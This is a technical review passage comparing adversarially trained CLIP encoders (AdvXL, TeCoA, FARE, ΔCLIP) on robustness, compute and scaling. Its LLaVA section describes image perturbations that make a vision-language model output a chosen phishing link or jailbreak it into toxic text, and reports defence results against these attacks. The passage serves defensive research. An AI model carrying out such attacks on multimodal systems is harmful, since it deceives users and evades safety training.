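LAION-400M contains only image-text pairs for which CLIP produced similar image and text vectors, and it was also filtered for sexual content. Wang and colleagues still call it relatively non-curated. The dataset consists of links to images, not the image files, and some links no longer work. Xing and colleagues needed one million pairs and had to sample them from the entries that still worked. Two groups that train on LAION-400M at different times may therefore use somewhat different images.

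The 1.3 billion pairs in DataComp-1B are roughly a tenth of a candidate pool from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The dataset's filter also used CLIP scores, and it favored images that resemble ImageNet's training images. Some of DataComp-1B's advantage on ImageNet tests may come from this selection, not just its size. AdvXL's largest runs made about four passes through the dataset.

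Filtering with CLIP removes many captions unrelated to their images, but the remaining captions are not equivalent to class labels. A caption may describe only one of several objects, or give a product name that says little about the object. A batch may also contain two photographs of foxes with captions that fit either one. The loss still treats the second caption as wrong for the first photograph, so an attack can raise the loss by moving the first photograph's embedding towards the second caption's, a mistake that would not matter for classification.

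Researchers have tried two ways to deal with the noise. *Double Visual Defense* mixes the web captions one to one with captions written by a model. Xing and colleagues add penalties that keep the features of an attacked image close to those of the clean image and to those from the original CLIP.

Batch size also matters because it sets the number of wrong captions each image is compared with. The original CLIP used batches of about 32,000 pairs. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, batches smaller than 256 worked poorly. Going from 256 to 512 or 1,024 raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, possibly because a joint attack on more images is harder to optimise in a few steps.

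### How the caption-trained encoder becomes a 1,000-class classifier

After the web stage, the image encoder can classify ImageNet images only by comparing them with text vectors for class names, whereas the final AdvXL models are ordinary classifiers with 1,000 outputs. In their public repository, Wang and colleagues list DataComp-1B and ImageNet-1k as the training data for both ViT-H and ViT-g, without saying which stage uses which. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes adversarial pretraining on image-text pairs followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, as does *Robust-LLaVA*. If so, the 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels are 30 passes through ImageNet-1k, and the 6.4 million at 336 pixels are another five.

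The size of the released model supports this. The ViT-g weights file on Hugging Face, UCSC-VLAA's *AdvXL-ViT-g14*, is 4.05 GB. At four bytes each, the network's 1.013 billion weights account for that size, which leaves no room for a text encoder of any useful size.

The repository's instructions and the paper's main text don't specify how the classification layer is initialized. It could start from the text vectors for the 1,000 class names, and the network would then classify ImageNet images fairly well even before fine-tuning. It could also start from random numbers, which seemed to damage good features early in training in other experiments. Anyone reproducing the recipe would have to try both.

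AdvXL separates an image encoder from its text encoder and then trains it adversarially on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues blamed that separation for the poor result of the model they initialized from CLIP. AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g reached 69.8% and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after the same separation, so losing the text encoder evidently does not rule out a good result. The two cases are not closely comparable, though, because AdvXL's encoders were much larger and were already robust before the ImageNet training.

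### What captions add to labels

Captions can name far more things than a list of 1,000 classes, along with materials, actions and settings. They also come with a ready-made geometry. If two captions have a cosine similarity of c, then for any image vector u,

$$|u\cdot v_1 - u\cdot v_2| \;\le\; \|v_1 - v_2\| = \sqrt{2-2c}$$

For two captions about similar animals, with c = 0.9, an image's similarity scores can differ by at most 0.45. For unrelated captions, with c = 0.2, the limit is 1.26. The image encoder therefore has to place related things near each other from the start, while a new classification layer would have to learn which classes are related. Wang and colleagues suggest that language supervision lets the network learn these relations, but they did not test this by comparing training with labels and training with captions on the same images.

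Xing and colleagues came closer to such a test, again by fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32. The table gives average robust accuracy over 14 datasets other than ImageNet, under AutoAttack at 1/255. All four runs penalize departures from the original CLIP's predictions.

| Training images | Text | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | class names | cross-entropy | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | class names | contrastive | 33.3% |
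| ImageNet | descriptions written by a model | contrastive | 36.9% |
| One million web images | web captions | contrastive | 37.7% |

Changing the loss alone did not help. Replacing class names with descriptions of up to about 50 words raised robust accuracy by about three points on the same images, and using web images and captions added less than one more point. The runs with descriptions and with web data also used the penalty on features, but adding that penalty to cross-entropy training left robust accuracy at 33.9%, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Richer text therefore seems to matter more than the source of the images, at least with about a million images.

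On ImageNet itself, however, using descriptions instead of class names lowered robust accuracy from 37.2% to 34.3%. Captions therefore help except on the classes that the labels name, where labels work better. AdvXL's main scores are for ImageNet, after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, so captions may help there only by making a billion unlabelled images usable.

Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that training on image-text pairs, and not scale alone, is the critical factor for robustness. They fitted a linear map from each robust image encoder's features to the image vectors of an ordinary CLIP model, then used CLIP's text vectors to classify images attacked with PGD-10 at 1/255. ViT-H and ViT-g from AdvXL kept much of their robustness on a range of datasets. Encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse, and in an earlier version of the test, in *Robust-LLaVA*, the ViT-B and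 ResNet-101 fell below 60% on every dataset.

That conclusion is stronger than this test can support. The largest ImageNet-only encoder tested, a ConvNeXt-L, had 198 million weights, while ViT-H had 632 million and had seen about a thousand times as many different images. The test included no encoder of AdvXL's size trained on a comparable amount of labelled data. It does show that AdvXL's features still fit CLIP's text vectors well after 35 epochs of labelled training on ImageNet.

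### Copies of test images in the web data

ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so a web dataset may contain copies of its test images. A network adversarially trained on such a copy, with a caption naming the object, might resist attacks on that test image more easily than attacks on a new one. Wang and colleagues do not report checking for copies. DataComp's creators removed near-duplicates of their evaluation images, including ImageNet's, from the candidate pool, so the risk is smaller for ViT-H and ViT-g than for the networks trained on LAION-400M.

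The possible effect is easy to bound. Suppose a share q of the test images have copies in the training data, and the network withstands every attack on those. If its robust accuracy on the other images is r, the measured figure is

$$q + (1-q)\,r$$

which is too high by q(1 − r). For the original CLIP, Radford and colleagues searched for overlap between the training data and 35 test sets and found a median of 2.2%. With q = 2.2%, the 62.2% measured for the ViT-L on LAION-400M would correspond to 61.3% on unseen images. The same network trained on ImageNet-1k alone scored 54.7%, so copies could account for about one point of the 7.5-point difference unless they are much more common in LAION-400M than in CLIP's data. Removing test images with a close match in LAION-400M and recalculating the score would settle it without any retraining.

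## Robust CLIP encoders: adversarial pretraining against adversarial fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images from an unfamiliar dataset using their class names, which is called zero-shot classification. Ordinary CLIP does this well only on clean images. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) reports that CLIP's ViT-L/14 had 74.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 0.0% under attack at 2/255.

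One way to get a robust encoder of this kind is to fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder briefly against attacks. The other is to train adversarially on web data from the beginning, as in AdvXL. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, but it has to make the encoder robust without harming its performance on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

### Fine-tuning towards class names or towards the original features

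The first method, TeCoA, comes from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It trains the image encoder to match each perturbed image with the text for its class. Let φ be the image encoder, ψ the frozen text encoder and t_k a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for class k. Leaving out CLIP's temperature, the objective for an image x of class y is

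$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with the class texts as a fixed final layer. CLIP already classifies ImageNet well with those texts, so training starts with a low clean loss. Liu and colleagues, whose CLIP-initialized model did poorly on ImageNet, did not have that advantage.

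Mao and colleagues reported an average gain of over 31 points in robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), they trained for ten epochs with two-step attacks at 1/255, and Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with ten-step attacks, two epochs and a different optimiser.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in TeCoA. Training against 1,000 fixed texts can distort the features of everything those texts do not name. The cosine also ignores the length of the image vector, so training may change that length arbitrarily, and models that use the raw vector then receive unfamiliar input. Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the perturbed image's vector close to the one that the original encoder φ_org gave the clean image:

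$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

A small loss preserves the match with any text. Write a for the original vector and b for the new one. For every text vector v,

$$|\cos(b,v)-\cos(a,v)|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|b-a\|}{\|a\|}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues prove this for two encoders given the same image, but the argument also works if b comes from a perturbed image. If no attack can move b further than r from a, the score of the right class can fall by at most 2r/‖a‖, and the score of a wrong class can rise by at most the same amount. No attack can therefore change the decision if the original encoder was right by a margin of more than 4r/‖a‖. For a margin of 0.04, r would have to be below 1% of ‖a‖. This condition is strict, but an encoder can resist attacks without meeting it.

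For their main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step attacks. They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. Counting K + 1 passes per sample gives a similar figure, since 2.56 million samples with 11 passes each make about 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP. The table gives their results for ViT-L/14, with robust accuracy measured against the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack.

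| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on. On the other datasets, the two methods are about equally robust after training at 4/255. FARE's clean accuracy there is 6.9 points higher than TeCoA's but still 12 points lower than the original CLIP's.

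### The ΔCLIP recipe and its cost

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues use adversarial pretraining, which takes more compute than fine-tuning. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, is a ViT-H/14 trained in three stages on DataComp-1B with the adversarial contrastive loss. The last column gives the image encoder's estimated compute, calculated with the rule that reproduced AdvXL's figures.

| Image size | Attack | Radius | Samples | Compute, in 10¹⁰ GFLOPs |
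|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 64 |
| 224 pixels | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 34 |
| 336 pixels | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 25 |

As in AdvXL, the text encoder stays frozen after clean training. A second loss trains the model to generate the caption, and adding it improved both clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod.

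ΔCLIP's total of about 123 units is roughly twice the published figure for AdvXL's ViT-g and more than 500 times the figure for FARE's two epochs, which is about 0.23 units. But FARE starts from a trained CLIP encoder, and training a ViT-L/14 on 12.8 billion samples at 224 pixels took about 104 units. ΔCLIP also needs a clean training run for its text encoder, and the image side of that run took about 35 units if it used the same image sizes. With this earlier training included, FARE takes about 104 units and ΔCLIP about 158. Fine-tuning uses much less compute mainly because someone else has already trained CLIP.

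### Zero-shot accuracy at the same radius

Wang and colleagues tested the encoders under the same two Auto-PGD attacks at 4/255, on 1,000 random images per dataset. The TeCoA and FARE encoders are the ViT-L/14 versions trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Dataset | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
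| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 74.4 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 91.3 / 81.5 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 37.8 / 8.5 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| Flowers | 38.4 / 12.4 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 22.5 / 6.5 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |
| Mean of nine datasets unrelated to ImageNet | 47.8 / 23.3 | 56.6 / 23.8 | 73.0 / 56.3 |

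ΔCLIP leads by 17.5 points on ImageNet, even though TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels and ΔCLIP did not. Its lead is nearly twice as large on the nine other datasets, which include cars, flowers and EuroSAT's satellite photographs. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet because its images are not varied enough. On the satellite photographs, however, all three encoders do about as badly as guessing among the ten classes or worse, even though ΔCLIP trained on billions of web images.

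The models faced the same attack but differ in most other respects. ΔCLIP has about twice as many weights as the others, takes larger images, and was trained against a larger radius in its last stage. It was trained on 5.76 billion attacked samples, about 2,250 times as many as either of the other two. The clean data also differs. An ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M reached 89.6% on the cars, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's CLIP, so web data other than OpenAI's may account for some of ΔCLIP's lead there.

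These differences also complicate the claim that robustness came with little or no loss of clean accuracy. ΔCLIP averages 73.0% on the nine datasets, about the same as the 72.7% of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but a ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B without adversarial examples would probably have scored higher than either.

A fairer test would use FARE to fine-tune a clean ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B, then compare the result with ΔCLIP. Model size need not prevent this, since *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that FARE also works on ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, with tests at 2/255.

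### Captioning and question answering in LLaVA

CLIP encoders also process images for larger models. In LLaVA, a small network converts CLIP's image features into input for a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. An attacker can perturb the image to make the correct text less likely. FARE was designed for use in such models. Its features stay close to CLIP's, so it can replace CLIP in a trained LLaVA model without retraining.

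Wang and colleagues instead trained LLaVA on ΔCLIP's features. The table gives scores on clean images and under adversarial perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. Answer scores are accuracies.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions, CIDEr | VQAv2 questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5% / 0.3% / 0.0% |
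| TeCoA | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 61.8% / 31.3% / 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4% / 30.5% / 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8% / 59.6% / 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, tuned against attacks at 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 73.8% / 64.9% / 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP, tuned against attacks at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5% / 61.0% / 52.4% |

LLaVA scores higher with ΔCLIP at a radius of 8/255 than with FARE at 4/255. If the TeCoA and FARE encoders were put into a LLaVA trained on ordinary CLIP features, part of ΔCLIP's lead comes from using a language model that had adapted to ΔCLIP.

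The attacker may also want LLaVA to output specific text, such as a link to a phishing site. Schlarmann and colleagues found that 10,000 attack steps were needed to judge a defence against this attack, because 500 steps succeeded much less often. At a perturbation radius of 4/255, the attack worked every time on ordinary CLIP and never on the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at that radius. TeCoA and FARE therefore have to be compared on a harder attack or on caption quality.

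Adversarially pretrained encoders also seem to help against jailbreaks, in which an altered image gets the model to write harmful text. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 128/255 and, over 1,200 prompts, counted 503 toxic outputs with CLIP, 299 with FARE, 272 with AdvXL's ViT-H and 137 with its ViT-g. The ViT-H is barely better than FARE despite its size and training, so pretraining at 4/255 does not guarantee robustness at such a large radius.

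LLaVA scored 93.2 on COCO captions at 4/255 with the robust ViT-g as its only encoder, but 18.1 when it used ordinary CLIP as well. An attacker could apparently exploit the weaker encoder, so adding a robust encoder does not protect a model that still relies on a weak one.

### Adversarial instruction tuning

The last two rows of the LLaVA table are versions of Δ²LLaVA, in which the language side also trains against attacks. LLaVA normally learns to follow instructions by predicting each word of a correct answer from the words before it. In adversarial instruction tuning, an attack perturbs the image to make those predictions worse, and the model learns to give the correct answer anyway. Wang and colleagues used three attack steps at 4/255 for one version and five at 8/255 for the other.

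The extra training is most useful against strong attacks. Tuning at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy by 1.4 points at 4/255 and by 11.3 points at 8/255, but lowered it by 5.3 points on clean images. It also lowered COCO scores at 4/255, from 100.1 to 95.4. For captioning, the version tuned at 4/255 is the better choice unless attacks at 8/255 are the main concern.

The method fails without a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues report that training collapsed completely when they started from ordinary CLIP. Malik and colleagues saw the same failure in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where the mean captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the model still scored zero under their strongest attack.

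The two groups differ on whether to keep training the encoder during this stage. Wang and colleagues trained it at a twentieth of the usual learning rate. Malik and colleagues got better results when they froze it than when they updated it, with mean captioning scores of 43.5 and 35.1 respectively under their strongest attack at 8/255. Instruction data may be too narrow to maintain the robustness learned from web images, but a lower learning rate might also have preserved it.

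### Encoders of the same size

Malik and colleagues removed two of the mismatches in the comparison with ΔCLIP. They tested a ViT-L/14 adversarially pretrained on web data and retrained FARE at 336 pixels, so that both encoders had the same size and input resolution. The table gives mean CIDEr scores over two captioning datasets, with 500 images from each. The weaker attack tries to disrupt one correct caption per image. The stronger one uses several, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

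| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Weaker attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, ViT-L | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Adversarial web pretraining, ViT-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Adversarial web pretraining, ViT-H | 100.0 | 69.6 | 44.2 |
| Web pretraining, then ImageNet (AdvXL), ViT-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only, ViT-B | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 |

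At equal size, the web-pretrained encoder scores 28.5 points higher than FARE on captioning under the stronger attack, while going from ViT-L to ViT-H adds fewer than three points. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning, at least for captioning. The web-pretrained ViT-L is also more accurate than FARE on question answering, at 25.9% compared with 14.2%.

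The AdvXL row suggests that fine-tuning on ImageNet labels makes an encoder worse at captioning, with or without attacks. Malik and colleagues describe the web-pretrained encoders as AdvXL models without this final fine-tuning stage. If the pretraining was otherwise the same, the fine-tuning lowered the ViT-H's score by 17 points on clean images and 11 under the stronger attack. Training on class labels does little to make an encoder retain details such as actions, positions and printed words, which captions and answers need.

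Adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning have not been compared with matched data and compute. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's low robustness to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's features, but FARE also trains on very few attacked images. Fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of web images, with and without the requirement, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Newer fine-tuning methods

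Later work has improved fine-tuning, but by much less than the gap between it and ΔCLIP. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce DAFT, which adds a caption-based penalty to FARE's loss. The penalty applies unless the perturbed image is closer, by a set margin, to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They trained every method on COCO's captioned photographs and tested a ViT-L/14 on 11 other datasets. At 4/255, mean robust accuracy was 16.5% for TeCoA, 21.6% for FARE and 23.0% for DAFT. In LLaVA, DAFT beat FARE by 2.1 points in CIDEr and 0.9 points in answer accuracy.

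The choice of training images seems to matter more than the new loss. The FARE encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet averages 31.0% on the same 11 datasets at the same radius, 9.4 points more than the version trained on COCO, a much smaller dataset. The test samples and some settings differ, but the gap is large for one method on one architecture, and it fits the view that too little variety in the data hurts fine-tuning.

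The web-caption fine-tuning of Xing and colleagues supports this too, since its results improved steadily as they added more image-text pairs. They trained on a single GPU against attacks at radius 1/255, and the encoder's average accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% at that radius to 4.0% at 4/255. For TeCoA, trained in the same way, it fell from 32.2% to 2.5%. These percentages are not comparable with ΔCLIP's 56.3%, because their encoder is far smaller and was trained at a quarter of the radius.

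Their experiments also show that FARE is not always the better fine-tuning method. With the small encoder and two-step attacks, it had the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned models, at 59.5%, but only 21.0% robust accuracy at 1/255, 11 points below TeCoA. To find a better compromise between clean and robust accuracy, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a limit on feature changes that varies from image to image, based on how the text encoder responds.

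### Results that fell under stronger attacks

TGA-ZSR, a fine-tuning method that trains the encoder to attend to the image regions that match the class text, lost nearly all its measured robustness when the attack changed. Xing and colleagues re-implemented it on ImageNet and measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255, among the best results in their comparison, and 38.2% under another ten-step attack. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 0.07%. The other fine-tuned models lost only one or two points, so AutoAttack's strength alone does not explain the drop. The most likely reason is that TGA-ZSR's training had made the gradients misleading for the short attacks.

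This may be a failure of the new version rather than the original model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* points out that the original TGA-ZSR was trained only on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images at 64 × 64 pixels) and that its settings work poorly on ImageNet. Either way, an evaluation using only PGD-10 would have ranked a model with almost no robustness near the top.

Malik and colleagues' stronger captioning attack lowered every score, but it hurt fine-tuned encoders more. FARE lost two thirds of its score and the web-pretrained ViT-L lost about a third, so the gap between them grew from 25.1 to 28.5 points. For question answering, the gap grew from 6.6 to 11.7 points.

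The zero-shot results for ΔCLIP come from two gradient-based attacks. These are much stronger than PGD-10, but the full AutoAttack set also includes the gradient-free Square Attack, which can reveal false robustness caused by misleading gradients. Running the full set on ΔCLIP would take little compute compared with training. Stanford Cars would be a good place to start, because the robust accuracy of 88.0% is only 3.7 points below clean accuracy.

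## How robust accuracy changed with model size, data and training length

The encoders trained on attacked web images from the start were mostly larger than the fine-tuned ones, and they trained for longer on more varied data. The best evidence on how much each difference matters comes from eight AdvXL runs, in which Wang and colleagues varied the model, the dataset and the number of samples. The table describes the first stage of each run. In the second stage, every network trained on another 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels with three attack steps. The compute column covers both stages, in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs.

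| Model | First-stage dataset | Samples | Image size and attack steps | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 112 pixels, 1 | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 112 pixels, 1 | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 256 million | 112 pixels, 2 | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 112 pixels, 1 | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
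| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 112 pixels, 1 | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 84 pixels, 2 | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112 pixels, 1 | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 pixels, 2 | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Wang and colleagues mention the 5,000 RobustBench images only for AutoAttack, so they probably ran PGD-20 on all 50,000 validation images. In that case, the gap between two rows has a sampling error of at most about ±0.6 points.

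### Pairs of runs that differ in one respect

Replacing ViT-B with ViT-L on ImageNet-1k raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points, from 52.5% to 54.7%. The paper's text gives this gain as 1.8 points, which is the gain in clean accuracy. It also describes ViT-L as having about twice as many weights as ViT-B, but ViT-L usually has 307 million and ViT-B 86 million, a ratio of 3.6.

Switching the ViT-L's first stage from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, while keeping the number of samples at 256 million, added 1.4 points. That many samples is 200 passes through ImageNet-1k but only about 20 through ImageNet-21k. Since the larger set includes the smaller one, the network trained on each ImageNet-1k image about a tenth as often and still did better on the ImageNet-1k test. The number of classes also rose from 1,000 to about 19,000, so the gain may come partly from finer labels.

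Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that weights from clean pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave no benefit over those from ImageNet-1k. The networks and schedules differ, but extra images may help more when the network trains on attacked versions of them. The 1.4-point gain could be a slight overestimate. In the first version of the AdvXL paper, the ViT-L on ImageNet-1k scored 55.0%, which would make the gain 1.1 points.

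Training the ViT-L on 789 million ImageNet-21k samples instead of 256 million, or about 60 passes through the same images instead of 20, raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 58.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried longer training on ImageNet-1k and report diminishing gains, but give no figures. They conclude that the variety of the data is crucial, but in these two comparisons longer training raised accuracy more than the larger dataset did. However, the longer run took twice as much compute, while switching to the larger dataset required no more.

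### ViT-H on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k

On ImageNet-1k, ViT-H took more than three times as much compute as ViT-L and scored only 0.2 points higher, well within sampling error. In the first version of the paper, ViT-H scored 0.2 points lower. On ImageNet-21k, with 789 million samples, it scored 2.2 points higher than ViT-L. Wang and colleagues infer that larger models need a larger training set to reach their potential, and compare this to a finding that language models and their training data should grow in equal proportion.

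Overfitting is a plausible reason. In the ImageNet-1k run, ViT-H was trained on the same 1.28 million images 200 times. Its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher than ViT-L's, so the extra size helped with unmodified images. But of the images that each model classified correctly without an attack, ViT-H still classified 71.8% correctly under attack, compared with 73.1% for ViT-L. Measuring robust accuracy on the training images could test this explanation, because an overfitted ViT-H should be far ahead of ViT-L there.

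The two comparisons also differ in training length, since the ImageNet-21k runs used about three times as many samples. The larger model may therefore have needed longer training rather than more varied images. Two further runs would separate these possibilities: ViT-H on ImageNet-1k with 789 million samples, and ViT-H on ImageNet-21k with 256 million.

ViT-H also differs from ViT-L in patch size and number of attack steps. In the first stage, ViT-H had 64 tokens on ImageNet-1k and 36 on ImageNet-21k, while ViT-L had 49 on both. If having fewer tokens hurt ViT-H, its 2.2-point lead on ImageNet-21k understates the benefit of its size there. The regularisation may also have suited one model better than the other. The pattern is suggestive, but one run of each is too few to establish how much data a model of a given size needs.

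### The runs on web images

The two highest scores in the table come from web data. ViT-H on DataComp-1B scored 6.0 points higher than ViT-L on LAION-400M, but the gain cannot all be attributed to the larger dataset, because the ViT-H run also had twice as many samples, smaller images, smaller patches and an extra attack step in the first stage.

Each web run is easier to compare with the ImageNet-21k run of the same model, because the two share the same image size and number of attack steps. ViT-L's robust accuracy was 3.9 points higher with 2.56 billion samples from LAION-400M than with 789 million from ImageNet-21k. ViT-H's was 7.7 points higher with 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B than with ImageNet-21k. In both web runs, the model also learned from captions instead of class labels, and from a text encoder already trained on clean web images.

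On ImageNet-21k, training ViT-L on 3.1 times as many samples added 2.2 points. At that rate, the extra samples alone would explain roughly 2.3 of ViT-L's 3.9-point gain at 2.56 billion samples, and 3.7 of ViT-H's 7.7-point gain at 5.12 billion. The remaining 1.6 and 4.0 points would come from the change of data and loss. The rate would probably fall after hundreds of passes through the same 13 million images, in which case the web data would explain more of the gain. But ViT-H may benefit more from long training than ViT-L does, so the extra samples could explain more of its gain than this estimate suggests.

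DataComp-1B was filtered to favor images similar to those in ImageNet, which may also account for part of ViT-H's gain. Training ViT-H on an equally large web dataset without that filter would show how much the filter contributed.

### Points gained per doubling of compute

From the ViT-B on ImageNet-1k to the ViT-H on DataComp-1B, robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points while compute rose about 77-fold:

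$$\frac{68.2-52.5}{\log_2(38.6/0.5)} \approx \frac{15.7}{6.3} \approx 2.5 \text{ points per doubling}$$

This average conceals large differences between the individual steps.

| Change | Gain in robust accuracy | Compute multiplied by | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L, ImageNet-1k | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, ImageNet-1k | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, ViT-L | 1.4 | 1.0 | no extra compute |
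| 256 to 789 million samples, ViT-L on ImageNet-21k | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, ImageNet-21k | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-21k to LAION-400M, ViT-L | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-21k to DataComp-1B, ViT-H | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

A group with a fixed dataset the size of ImageNet-1k would gain far less than 2.5 points from its next doubling of compute if it used that compute for a larger model. The largest gains per doubling came from steps that added both data and samples. The last two rows somewhat overstate the gains per doubling for the web runs, because the compute figures leave out the clean training of the text encoder. Adding the rough estimate of 3.9 units for the ViT-L run lowers its rate from 2.8 points per doubling to about 2.1.

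Wang and colleagues saw no saturation at 5.12 billion samples, which fits the high rate in the last row. But robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which was 83.3% in that run, so the rate must eventually fall unless clean accuracy also keeps rising.

Part of the improvement in robust accuracy reflects better classification. The first ViT-B kept 71.9% of its correct answers under attack. If the ViT-H on DataComp-1B had kept the same share, its clean accuracy of 83.3% would have given a robust accuracy of 59.9%. It kept 81.9% of its correct answers. About half of the 15.7-point gain therefore corresponds to higher clean accuracy, and the other half to correct answers that are harder to overturn.

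### Final results under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues gave the two largest models a short third stage of training at 336 pixels, then tested them with AutoAttack. The table compares these two models with the strongest earlier ones the paper lists. The attack radii are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. All the models were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Model | Compute | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
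|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 2.0 | 75.2% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, tested at 224 pixels | 1.8 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem, tested at 320 pixels | 1.8 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% | not tested | not tested |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
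| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ViT-g beat Swin-L, the previous best, by 11.4 points with about twelve times the compute. This gap equals 570 of the 5,000 test images, far more than sampling error could explain. ViT-H had already achieved most of the gain, beating Swin-L by 10.2 points with 7.5 times the compute.

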